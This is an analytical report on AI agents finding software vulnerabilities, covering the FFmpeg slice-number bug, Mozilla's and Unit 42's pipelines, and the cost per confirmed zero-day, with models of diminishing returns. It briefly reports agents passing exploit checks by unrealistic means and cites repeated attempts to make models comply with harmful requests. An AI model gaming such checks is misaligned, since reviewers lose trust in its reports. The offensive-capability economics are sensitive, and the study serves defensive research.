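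The FFmpeg flaw is easier to follow. H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to and uses it to check whether neighbouring blocks are in the same slice. Each entry has 16 bits and can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, which it reserves to mean "no slice".

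FFmpeg numbered slices with a 32-bit counter and set no upper limit on it. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice got the number 65,535, and FFmpeg treated the empty entries beside the frame as blocks in that slice. It then wrote outside its allocated memory. Carlini and colleagues thought this would be hard to exploit because it affected only a few bytes. The fix, in the commit log of FFmpeg (2026), rejects slice numbers of 65,535 or more.

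Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means they keep an input and try variations on it if it makes the program execute code that earlier inputs didn't reach. A frame with 60,000 slices can execute the same lines as one with six, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer to the bug. This is why testing tools could run the faulty line five million times without triggering the error.

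The frame also has to be very large. If every slice contains at least one 256-pixel block, 65,536 slices need 65,536 × 256 = 16,777,216 pixels, exactly the number in a 4,096 by 4,096 frame. Niedermayer (2019), in *tools/target_dec_fuzzer*, proposed the same number as the pixel limit for each frame in FFmpeg's fuzzing tool, to reduce timeouts. To trigger the flaw under that limit, a fuzzer would have had to produce the largest permitted frame and divide it into the smallest possible slices, though this doesn't prove that the limit is why fuzzers missed it.

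Continuous fuzzing was still finding bugs in FFmpeg, but it missed this one. The same log lists ten other fixes, made over about ten days in March, for bugs that fuzzing found.

Someone reading the code can find the flaw without hitting the right number by chance. The size of the table entries, the reserved value and the unlimited counter are all in the source, and together they show which number causes the collision. In Firefox, Mythos Preview found a similar bug that fuzzers had also missed for years. An HTML table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit field.

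People have used the same kind of reasoning to find what fuzzers miss. Galloway (2024), a Google security engineer, noticed that the fuzzing setup for the video decoder dav1d limited frame size, but some real users had no such limit. Galloway investigated the difference and found an integer overflow. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives another reason for missed flaws. Poppler, a library for displaying PDFs, had 16 fuzzers covering about 60% of its code, but they got no feedback from the external libraries it relied on, so they missed a flaw that let a malicious file take over a user's machine.

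### What a crash can confirm

In early experiments, Mozilla used models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for bugs by reading risky code without running it, but the models produced too many false reports to be practical. Mozilla credits the later improvement to agents that can create and run their own test cases.

Memory errors are especially suitable because AddressSanitizer can confirm when a test has triggered one. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead explains that an agent either triggers AddressSanitizer or is told to keep working until it does. The agent can therefore revise its hypothesis after each failed test, and the maintainer receives a successful test that reproduces the bug.

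Even so, Mozilla had some false positives, though fewer than 15. Most came from agents changing something an attacker couldn't, such as switching on a setting meant for testing. AddressSanitizer correctly detected a memory error in these cases, but it wasn't a vulnerability in Firefox as people use it. A crash also doesn't show how much harm a flaw could do. Mozilla usually rates a memory error as high severity based on its symptoms, without trying to build an exploit.

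False reports are much more common when agents don't have to demonstrate a flaw. Li and colleagues also ran agents on 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects. In C and C++ code, two of Codex's 22 warnings were false, compared with 40 of Claude Code's 54. In Java, seven of Codex's 22 warnings and 63 of Claude Code's 77 were false. Claude Code often reported suspicious code before checking whether bad data could reach it. These rates are approximate because the researchers used Codex to judge the warnings, including its own, and checked only a sample by hand.

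Flaws in business logic or access rules have no equivalent of AddressSanitizer. If a shop's website lets one customer open another's invoice, the code may be running as written. Recognising the flaw requires knowing who should be allowed to see the invoice, and that rule may not be in the code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could reliably work out what code was meant to do, and that it found ways to log in without a password. But they acknowledge that they couldn't validate such findings as dependably as memory errors, and they gave no details because none of the examples had been patched.

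Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* suggests that agents can find these flaws in large numbers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 8% were of the kinds fuzzers usually find. Many of the others involved access control, or let an attacker inject code or read files outside a permitted folder. The share of memory errors was low partly because only 39 of the projects were written in C or C++, where such errors are most common.

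Unit 42's system confirmed each finding by replaying a demonstration in a clean environment. This works well for some flaws that don't cause a crash. For example, a test can check whether a program returned a file from outside the permitted folder. Replaying works less well for access rules, because it can show that a user opened a record but not that the developers meant to forbid it. Agents can find logic flaws, but someone who knows the software may still have to confirm them.

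### A new kind of search, or a better reviewer?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* gives the best evidence that this is a better version of human review. Mozilla explains that elite researchers find bugs that fuzzers can't, largely by reasoning through source code, and that Mythos Preview does the same. It judged that an elite researcher could have found every bug it had seen from the model. That judgement was made in hindsight, and most bugs look findable once someone has explained them. But Mozilla has years of experience with reports from top researchers, so it is in a good position to compare.

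The agents also miss bugs much as human reviewers do. They struggle with long files and unfamiliar functions, and different models find different flaws. In Unit 42's comparison across 14 projects, the model with the most findings had 235, 185 of which no other model found.

If AI agents offer a new kind of search, it is because they combine this reasoning with automated testing at scale. The pipeline demonstrated one Firefox bug by simulating a malicious DNS server, which gives browsers false information about internet addresses. Another bug, 15 years old, depended on unusual interactions between distant parts of the browser. A skilled person could build either test but would rarely have time to build one for each of hundreds of guesses that might be wrong.

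Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its figures imply that the AI pipeline found about 345 of them, outsiders reported 41, and fuzzing and other internal methods found about 37. The counts show that many bugs remained for a different method to find. They aren't a fair comparison of the methods, though, because fuzzers had already spent years finding the bugs they could, and the AI pipeline was new.

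The agents seem to be doing a familiar kind of review in far greater quantity and testing each guess. The OpenBSD flaw fits this view. The experts who studied the function in 2019 had the skill to understand it, but they were investigating a different problem, and nobody was paying for a thousand more attempts.

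## How many vulnerabilities does a given budget buy?

Published prices for a vulnerability found by AI range from less than a dollar to about $5,000. Many come from companies that sell models or scanners, but a bigger problem is that the prices rarely measure the same thing. Three very different prices have come from the OpenBSD search alone, even though it was a single campaign with a single bill.

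### One search, three prices

The thousand Mythos Preview runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, or under $20 each on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so $50 would not reliably buy such a flaw. Carlini and colleagues write that the number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Other people made the opposite mistake and called it a "$20,000 bug". *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) points out that this assigns the cost of the whole search to one flaw, although the search produced several dozen findings. The paper takes "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives an average of $417 to $833 per finding. If it could mean as many as 60, the low end falls to about $330. The average per useful flaw would be higher if some of the findings were duplicates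 or harmless.

For a buyer who wants only the most serious flaw, $20,000 is the fairest of the three prices, because the whole campaign went into finding it, but even that may be too low. Suppose each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw. A thousand runs would then miss it 37% of the time (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), and a buyer who wanted a 95% chance of success would need about 3,000 runs, costing up to $60,000. The real chance per run could be much higher or lower, because a single success gives only a rough estimate.

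A study of smart contracts, which are small programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, shows the cost of failed runs more clearly. In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by MATS and Anthropic, ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The runs cost $3,476 in total, or $1.22 each on average, and found two zero-days. That is $1,738 per zero-day, nearly all of it spent on the 2,847 runs that found nothing.

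The agent confirmed both flaws by taking money from the contracts in a simulated blockchain. The simulated thefts averaged $1,847 per flaw, which would leave a profit of $109 before labor costs. Checking a single contract costs its owner $1.22, while an attacker has to search about 1,400 contracts to find one worth exploiting.

One of the best-known prices of 2026 has the same hindsight problem. In July the security company Searchlight Cyber reported a flaw in WordPress, the software behind about a third of all websites, that let an attacker take over a site without logging in. Its researcher Adam Kues had found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for about $25. According to *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), the $25 is half a week's allowance on a $200 subscription. The same work could cost a different amount through the API, where customers pay by the token.

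That figure is also the price of one success. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) calls the flaw the first of its kind in WordPress's core for almost a decade. A fair average would include the cost of the searches of WordPress that found nothing, by Kues and by everyone else, but nobody has counted those.

### What the other prices count

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger search. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The API bill was $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each flaw with a working exploit and a proposed patch. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), the system reproduced 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, so the cost per reproduced flaw was about $700.

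The choice of what to count matters even more for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Its often-quoted price of $152 is the cost per successful task, according to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. A successful task could be a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, an assessment of a report, or a bundle linking these. A single flaw could therefore produce several successes for each of the seven teams.

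The seven teams together spent $359,000 and found 72 distinct flaws, 54 planted and 18 real, or about $5,000 per flaw. This overstates what a single buyer would pay, because all seven teams searched the same code and each paid for its own search. Only $82,000 went to language models, and the rest went to other computing.

DARPA describes the $152 as spending "per competition task", which omits the word "success". *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a post by Aggarwal and Singh for the security company HackerOne, mentions the figure in the same sentence as the 18 real flaws, so a reader could easily mistake it for the cost of finding a zero-day. Dividing the competition's total spending by those 18 flaws would give about $20,000 each, but that overstates the cost because most of the work went into finding and patching planted flaws.

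The cheapest zero-days come from code that few people have examined. WordPress has more than a million plugins, many of them maintained by one volunteer with no security budget. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built a search system in three days, ran it for 72 hours, and found more than 300 critical zero-days in these plugins. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* reports an average cost of about $20 in tokens per zero-day. Steven Yu of TrendAI warned that the price depends heavily on the quality of the code and might not hold elsewhere.

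Costs are lower still for small JavaScript packages. In *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model, at an average of 8.9 cents per package. Their tests included 260 packages published in December 2025, which would cost about $23 to analyze at that average. The agents produced exploits that passed an automatic check for 84 of these packages, but manual review confirmed only 36. Three maintainers had acknowledged a flaw by the time they wrote the paper.

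The price per flaw is therefore 28 cents, 64 cents or $7.70, depending on who must confirm that a flaw is real. The lowest count of three is probably too strict, since a flaw may be real even if the maintainer hasn't replied. The study also gives a figure of 8.4 cents per valid exploit, but this leaves out packages that the agents failed to exploit.

*Revelio* (2026), which describes a system for finding memory errors, reports a similarly small bill of $300 for 19 zero-days in production software, or about $16 each. The costs were checked against the model providers' billing records.

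*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a system called GONDAR on 54 known Java flaws. GONDAR looks for places where a program does something risky with its input, such as running a system command. Its agents, working alongside a fuzzer, then try to build an input that reaches and misuses one of these places. With the strongest models, GONDAR exploited 37 to 41 of the flaws, at $66 to $74 each.

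The table compares these prices. The totals for the plugins and the Node.js packages are the average price multiplied by the number of items.

| Model | Target | Total spend | Found | Confirmed by | Cost each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several, 2025 | AI Cyber Challenge | $359,000 | 72, of which 54 planted | Competition tests | About $5,000 | Carney |
| GPT-5 | 2,849 smart contracts | $3,476 | 2 | Theft in a simulator | $1,738 | Xiao and colleagues |
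| OpenAI's cyber model | Linux kernel | $1.2 million | 948 | Working exploits | About $1,270 | OpenAI |
| Mythos Preview | OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | Several dozen | Second AI agent | $330–$830 | Carlini and colleagues |
| Mythos Preview | FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Several, no total given | AddressSanitizer | Unknown | Carlini and colleagues |
| Strongest models, 2025 | 54 known Java flaws | $2,429–$3,051 | 37–41 | Fuzzer's detectors | $66–$74 | Fleischer and colleagues |
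| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | WordPress core | About $25 | 1 | Working exploit | $25, with hindsight | Searchlight Cyber |
| AI pipeline | WordPress plugins | About $6,000 | Over 300 | Researchers, by hand | About $20 | Help Net Security |
| Revelio | Production software | $300 | 19 | Reported as zero-days | About $16 | *Revelio* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 known Java flaws | $148 | 29 | Fuzzer's detectors | $5.11 | Fleischer and colleagues |
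| GPT-5-mini | 260 Node.js packages | About $23 | 36 | Manual review | $0.64 | Ni and colleagues |

### Why the prices span four orders of magnitude

The highest price in the table is almost 8,000 times the lowest. Much of the difference comes from two quantities, how much it costs to search one target and how often a search finds something:

cost per finding = cost per search ÷ findings per search

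Each finding cost about 64 cents for the Node.js packages ($0.089 ÷ 0.14) and about $1,740 for the smart contracts ($1.22 ÷ 0.0007). A finding in the contracts cost about 2,700 times as much because each search cost about 14 times as much and findings were about 200 times rarer. The OpenBSD runs produced findings at a higher rate than the contract searches, between 2.4 and 6 per hundred runs, but each run cost up to $20.

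Preselection explains some of the difference in the searches' success rates. Ni and colleagues chose packages whose text matched patterns typical of risky code. Xiao and colleagues chose contracts that people were trading and that had at least $1,000 available, regardless of whether the code looked faulty. They also counted only flaws that yielded money. They expect attackers to lower their costs by first filtering out contracts that are unlikely to be exploitable.

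The number of vulnerabilities a budget buys also depends on how thoroughly people have already searched the code. The plugin researchers found more than 300 critical flaws in 95 logged tasks, while WordPress's core had gone almost a decade without a comparable flaw. The table still lists similar prices, $20 for a plugin flaw and $25 for the core flaw, because the first is an average over a whole campaign and the second is the cost of a single successful search.

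The cost per finding from a single search can differ several-fold depending on how severe a finding must be to count. Opus 4.6 found 112 Firefox bugs, of which 22 were vulnerabilities and 14 were high severity. Anthropic didn't publish what the search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed $5,000 to $20,000 for illustration. That would be $45 to $179 per bug, $227 to $909 per vulnerability and $357 to $1,429 per high-severity vulnerability.

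Turning a vulnerability into a working attack costs extra. Opus 4.6's two Firefox exploits cost about $2,000 each, counting failed attempts, and worked only with some of the browser's defences removed. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for an attack on Chrome and $5 million to $7 million for one on the iPhone, but those offers were for reliable, exclusive attacks on fully defended products, which may need several flaws working together. The gap between those offers and the $2,000 therefore isn't the profit on a single AI finding.

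Known flaws are cheaper to find because less of the money is spent searching clean code. In the GONDAR test, every project contained at least one flaw that the system could in principle exploit, and the researchers told it which type to look for. Someone searching for a zero-day also has to pay for searches of projects, files and flaw types that find nothing. Pesoli and colleagues argue that rediscovering known flaws is a useful check on a system but a poor measure of what new ones will cost.

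A low average cost per flaw can also mean that a search stopped after the easy flaws. In the same Java test, GPT-OSS-120B cost only $5.11 per flaw but missed 12 that Gemini 2.5 Pro exploited. Ordinary fuzzing exploited only eight flaws, at about $12 each, and it exploited no more when Fleischer and colleagues spent 33 times as much on it. A buyer who needs most of the flaws in a program has to pay for the expensive ones too.

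The prices also come from different dates. The AI Cyber Challenge used models from 2025, and costs have fallen since. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports that the best model at the time failed to find a certain flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine at a cost of $350, and that a later model found it for $4.24. Older tools could also cost a lot and find little. Li and colleagues ran one with Claude Sonnet 3.5 that cost up to $1,248 for a single project, and most of the specialised tools in their study produced many false alarms.

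### The cost of human checking

Most of these prices leave out the staff time needed to read each report, reproduce the flaw and decide whether it matters. Yu's team took 30 to 60 minutes to check each plugin flaw, and he called this the main bottleneck. Li and colleagues needed more than 150 hours to inspect 355 reports, an average of at least 25 minutes each, which suggests Yu's lower figure isn't unusual.

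Pesoli and colleagues add this work to the model bill. In a simplified form of their calculation:

cost per confirmed finding = (M + N × h × w) ÷ (N × p)

The cost per real vulnerability is M ÷ (N × p) for the model plus h × w ÷ p for the people who check its reports. M is the model bill, N the number of reports checked, h the hours per report, w the hourly cost of an expert, and p the share of reports that turn out to be real. The second part doesn't depend on M, so human checking costs the same even if the model becomes free.

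Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour. At that rate, checking a report for 30 to 60 minutes costs $50 to $250. If only one report in five is real, the cost rises to $250 to $1,250 per confirmed finding, because experts also have to check the four false ones.

Checking 300 plugin flaws by hand would take 150 to 300 hours and cost $15,000 to $75,000, compared with about $6,000 for the model. Checking would cost even more if the researchers' system had not already removed more than 80% of the false positives by testing each finding automatically.

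The Node.js study shows an even bigger difference. If each of the 84 exploits took as long to check as a plugin flaw, checking them all would cost $4,200 to $21,000, compared with a model bill of $23. Each of the 36 valid flaws would then cost about $120 to $580 instead of 64 cents. Many of the rejected exploits had passed the automatic check by unrealistic means, such as calling internal code that an outsider couldn't reach, so a person had to understand how the package worked to reject them.

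Pesoli and colleagues estimated that checking the 112 Firefox reports, at 30 minutes to two hours each, would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They did not measure what Mozilla spent. Their estimate shows that checking could cost as much as the search itself, even though all 112 reports described real bugs.

The $25 WordPress flaw needed human work too. Kues spent the following day working out what the model had done and writing a report for WordPress. If that took eight hours, it would cost $800 to $2,000 at the same rates, at least 32 times the $25 of the subscription that the model used.

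Human checking can cost less than running the model. Each OpenBSD finding cost $330 to $830 in model use, and checking it would add $50 to $250. Spending an hour checking each of the 948 flaws from OpenAI's Linux search would cost at most $237,000, compared with $1.2 million for the model. Kernel flaws may well take longer to check, though, and someone would also have to review the patches. Automatic confirmation can save much of this work, as AddressSanitizer did for FFmpeg, where Anthropic had seen no false positives.

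### What to budget for

For a hardened target such as an operating system, a reasonable estimate is about $400 to $2,200 per confirmed finding. The lower figure uses the lowest reading of the OpenBSD average cost, adds a half-hour check, and assumes every finding is real. The upper figure uses the highest reading, adds an hour of checking at $250, and assumes half the findings fail the check. OpenAI's Linux findings cost about $1,300 to $1,500 each, including checking, which is within this range even though they came from a different company and model.

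A small search of a hardened target could easily find nothing. At the OpenBSD rates, $500 buys about 25 runs, which would be expected to produce between 0.6 and 1.5 findings. If the runs were independent, the chance of finding nothing would be between 22% and 55%. It therefore makes more sense to budget for a whole campaign of $10,000 to $20,000, like those on FFmpeg and OpenBSD, though even that may not find a single critical flaw.

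For a neglected target, a reasonable estimate is $70 to $600 per confirmed finding, mostly for staff time. The lower figure covers a plugin flaw that cost $20 to find, plus half an hour of staff time to check it. The upper figure is the highest version of the Node.js estimate. Once staff time is included, the costs for the two kinds of target differ much less than their token bills do.

A budget of $100,000 would then buy roughly 45 to 250 confirmed flaws in hardened software, or 170 to 1,400 in neglected software, if the yield didn't fall as spending grew. Neither range includes the cost of building the search system or fixing the flaws it finds. For the neglected software, the planner would also need to find an expert with several hundred hours available.

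## Why does each further vulnerability cost more to find?

Flaws in a program cost more to find as a search goes on, because early runs pick up the easy ones and later runs mostly find the same ones again. The budgets above leave this out and assume that the hundredth flaw costs no more to find than the first. A short calculation shows how steeply the cost can rise. It also helps with the dispute over the 2026 models, because it separates an AI that makes searching cheaper from one that finds flaws no earlier search could reach.

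### Ten flaws, each half as easy as the last

Suppose one run has probability p of finding a certain flaw. It misses the flaw with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Adding this up over every flaw in the program gives the yield curve, the average number of distinct flaws found in n runs:

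S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Here p_i is the chance that a single run finds flaw i.

In a hypothetical program with ten flaws, each run has a 1/2 probability of finding the easiest flaw, 1/4 of finding the next easiest, and so on down to 1/1,024 for the hardest. Each run costs $20, which is about the upper limit on the average cost of an OpenBSD run.

| Runs | Total spend | Flaws found, on average | Cost of each extra flaw since the row above |
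|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $160 | 3.4 | – |
| 16 | $320 | 4.4 | About $170 |
| 32 | $640 | 5.3 | About $330 |
| 64 | $1,280 | 6.3 | About $670 |

Each doubling of the budget adds about one flaw, so each extra flaw costs about twice as much as the one before. After 16 runs, the searcher has probably found the three easiest flaws and probably missed the five hardest. Only the few in between are uncertain, and doubling the number of runs shifts this uncertain group by one flaw, toward the harder ones.

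When each further flaw costs more to find, the average price is lower than the price of the latest one. After 64 runs, the average is about $200 per flaw, but the latest flaw cost about $670. Most of the prices in the previous section were averages, so they probably understate what the next flaw in the same program would cost.

The cost of finding each further flaw rises steeply because the flaws differ in how hard they are to find. If a run had the same 1-in-100 chance of finding each of the ten flaws, 10 runs would find about 1.0 of them, 20 runs 1.8 and 40 runs 3.3. The cost per additional flaw would then rise only slowly until few were left.

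### Four years of fuzzing

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) looked for this pattern in nearly 300 open-source programs. They ran one fuzzer, LibFuzzer, for six hours on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and on 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability. They ran another, AFL, for four days on five programs and for 90 days on a sixth. Including repetitions, the experiments took more than four years of processor time.

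The results for 512 machines are estimates, calculated by dividing the time of every discovery by 512 rather than by running that many machines. This assumes that the machines share everything instantly and without overhead.

The results suggested two laws. The first is that twice as many machines find the same flaws in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to make 166 of the programs crash fell from almost six hours to under a minute. The second is that each doubling of the machines adds only a roughly constant number of new flaws in the same amount of time, so the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of flaws found. A straight line relating vulnerability counts to the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation in those counts.

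Böhme and Falk imagine Google fuzzing its software on 25,000 machines until nothing new turns up, then using 100 times as many and finding five more critical bugs. After Google fixed those, an attacker would need 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, to find another five.

For a single flaw, doubling the machines almost doubles the chance of finding it until discovery becomes likely, and then the chance levels off near 1. Adding up many such curves for flaws of very different difficulty gives a nearly straight line. Böhme and Falk simulated up to 1,000 flaws with a spread of difficulty like the one in the ten-flaw example. The resulting graphs resembled their measurements, so they concluded that real vulnerabilities have a similar spread. They also note that the law fails if all the flaws are equally hard to find or only one is left.

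Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) thought one of their results in *UniFuzz* might contradict the law. Their system spreads AFL's work over up to 128 processor cores. Coordinating the cores takes computing time, so many cores should do slightly worse than one core running for the same total time. Averaged over 12 programs, UniFuzz instead covered 9% more paths through the code at the smallest scale and 28% more at the largest.

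They traced the gain to AFL doubling the number of further variations it tries on an input when earlier ones lead to a new path. If one core works through two inputs in turn and both lead to the same new path, only the first gets the doubling, but if two cores try them at the same time, both can get it.

UniFuzz finds more paths than AFL on one core, but its returns also diminish. On FreeType, a font library, AFL on one core found 2,538 paths in 4 hours and 8,044 in 128 hours. UniFuzz found 2,895 and 13,221 with the same resources. Thus 32 times the effort yielded 3.2 times the paths with AFL and 4.6 times with UniFuzz. Later doublings of effort mostly added more paths than earlier ones, but the number of paths still grew far more slowly than the effort. These figures also count paths rather than vulnerabilities.

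Real searches are also less smooth than the formula. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects over more than four years. In many projects, the bugs came in bursts separated by slow periods. The formula can't produce bursts because it keeps every p_i fixed, while in a real search the probabilities change. When a fuzzer reaches a new part of a program, it gains a chance of finding every bug there. Some bugs also crash a program so often that the fuzzer seldom reaches the code behind them. These "fuzz blockers" made up 11% of the bugs that Google's system checked for the problem, and fixing one can expose others. A search that has found nothing for months may therefore still find more bugs.

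### Searches that dry up and searches that don't

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, put the slowdown into a single exponent. They model the rate of discovery R after a search has lasted for a time t as

R = C t^(−a)

C sets the starting rate of discovery, and a sets how fast that rate falls. Estimates based on earlier studies put a between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and at about 0.4 for bug bounties, which reward crowds of outside researchers for finding flaws.

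The number of flaws found between time 1 and time T is the area under this curve:

total = C × (T^(1−a) − 1) ÷ (1 − a)

If a is above 1, T^(1−a) shrinks towards zero as the search goes on, so the total can never exceed C ÷ (a − 1). With a = 2, the search makes 90% of all its finds by T = 10 and 99% by T = 100, after which more computing power adds almost none.

If a is below 1, the total number of finds keeps growing, though each find takes more effort than the last. With a = 0.4, the total grows roughly as T^0.6, so ten times the effort yields 10^0.6, or about four times, as many finds. A real program has a finite number of flaws, so this growth must eventually stop, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign that human researchers were near the limit.

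At a = 1, the total becomes C × ln T, and every doubling of effort adds the same number of flaws, which is Böhme and Falk's straight line. Their law therefore lies on the border between searches whose total eventually levels off and searches whose total keeps growing.

The starting rate matters much less in the long run. Lohn and Jackson estimated C at about 85 a week for a fuzzer and about 6 a week for a bounty crowd. With a = 3, which reproduces their estimate for the fuzzer, the fuzzer would find at most about 43 flaws, and the crowd would overtake it after about 16 weeks. The comparison is rough because the fuzzer's figures come from FFmpeg and the crowd's from bounty programmes.

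Fuzzing and bounty programmes both face a long tail of flaws that any one attempt will probably miss. Zhao and Liu (2016), in *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, found such a tail in 60,000 fuzzing runs that produced 4,000 crashes but only 363 distinct bugs. For bounty programmes, *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) uses a heavy-tailed model to argue that people will always find more vulnerabilities given enough resources. A crowd probably keeps finding flaws for longer than one person would, because a flaw that one member would almost never notice may be easy for another.

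Lohn and Jackson also considered two imaginary AI systems. One was as creative as the crowd but ten times as fast. The other was more creative: it started at the crowd's rate but had an exponent of 0.04, so it hardly slowed down. If "ten times as fast" means ten times as many attempts a week, the creative system would take about three years to overtake the fast one.

The exponent also implies that spreading a budget across several systems should yield more findings than spending it all on one. If the crowd's exponent applied to OpenBSD, spending $100,000 there instead of Anthropic's $20,000 would yield about 2.6 times as many findings, because 5^0.6 ≈ 2.6. Spending $20,000 on each of five similar systems would yield five times as many, because the first findings in each system are the cheapest. This is probably one reason the first sweeps across hundreds of projects in 2026 produced such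 large totals.

### Measured curves for language models

Language models show the same pattern outside security. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at solving maths problems and at getting models to comply with harmful requests. For any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with more attempts. The average across all problems falls much more slowly, because a long tail of problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. A version of Llama 3 8B had no such tail on the harmful requests, and its average didn't show this slower decline.

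The most useful data on vulnerabilities come from *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues built a scanner that turns patches for old CVEs into rules about risky code. The rules pick out places to check, and a language model judges each one. They scanned one version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. In each scan, the small model GPT-5-mini judged the same 8,115 places, at an average cost of about $161 per scan.

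Each of the ten scans reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the findings varied from scan to scan. Together the scans reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one.

| Scan | New findings, on average | Cost per new finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | 134 | $1.20 |
| Second | 32 | $5 |
| Third | 18 | $9 |
| Tenth | 5.5 | $29 |

Of the findings, 55 appeared in only one of the ten scans, so the tenth scan added an average of 5.5 new ones, whichever scan is counted as the tenth. By then, a new finding cost about 24 times as much as in the first scan.

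The curve is close to Böhme and Falk's law. Doubling the number of scans from one to two added 32 findings, and doubling it from five to ten added 35.

Wu and colleagues also used a method from ecology to estimate how many findings their scanner had yet to report. If many of the insect species trapped in a rainforest have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) had proposed treating bugs as species and test inputs as trapped insects. Researchers can then use the number of rare finds to estimate how many remain undiscovered and how likely the next input is to reveal something new. In his tests of one fuzzer on six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzing went on.

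For repeated scans, ecologists' Chao2 formula estimates the number of unseen findings as

unseen ≈ (m − 1)/m × Q1² ÷ (2 × Q2)

where m is the number of scans, Q1 the number of findings seen in exactly one scan and Q2 the number seen in exactly two. For Pillow, m was 10 and Q1 was 55. Wu and colleagues estimated a total of about 302, which leaves 59 unseen and implies that Q2 was about 23. Ten scans had therefore reported about 80% of what this scanner could report.

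Nobody confirmed that these findings were vulnerabilities, which is a serious problem for the estimate. A random false alarm looks just like a rare flaw because it turns up once and does not recur. If many of the 55 were false, the true curve flattens sooner and the total of 302 is too high.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a conventional code scanner, gives reason to worry about this. Snyk had language models scan the same code five times. Of the 158 findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the 161 other findings, 22 appeared in all five and 80 appeared in only one. Those 80 could be rare discoveries, mistakes or a mixture.

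Tests on known flaws avoid this problem. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models on 95 CVEs that the researchers' employer, AISLE, had already found with its own system. One pass over the code found on average 68% of what four passes found. The other three passes together found the remaining 32%, so each flaw they added cost about six times as much as a flaw from a single pass. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, which is help that a search for zero-days doesn't have.

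*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports a similar range for confirmed security flaws. One run found between 68% and 91% of what two runs found, depending on the model.

The formula may also overstate how much repeated runs help, because it assumes that the runs are independent. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* tested 50 models ten times each on 50 known flaws, chosen because models detect them unreliably. The results varied more than they would if the runs were independent. A model is therefore more likely to miss a flaw ten times in a row than its average success rate suggests.

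These studies measure unconfirmed findings or flaws that someone already knew about. For each of the big zero-day searches of 2026, only a single total is available. Anthropic gave the approximate number of findings after a thousand runs on OpenBSD, but not after 100 or 500, and OpenAI gave only a total of 948 Linux flaws. If either company published a list of which runs found which flaws, outsiders could plot how the number of distinct flaws grew with the number of runs and estimate how many were left for the same model to find.

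### A cheaper search or a new ability

If a better AI multiplies every p_i by k, the effect is about the same as multiplying the budget by k while the probabilities are small, because (1 − kp)^n is close to (1 − p)^(kn). If a better model raises a flaw's chance of being found per run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, 100 runs are about as likely to find it as 1,000 were before. In the ten-flaw example, doubling every probability cuts the number of runs needed to find 5.3 flaws from 32 to 16.

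The equivalence does not hold for the easiest flaws, because no probability can exceed 1, but those were already cheap to find. If the better model also costs more per run, its advantage shrinks proportionally. Using a model with k = 10 that costs five times as much per run has the same effect as only doubling the budget.

A new ability raises some p_i from zero, so runs can find flaws that no number of runs could have found before.

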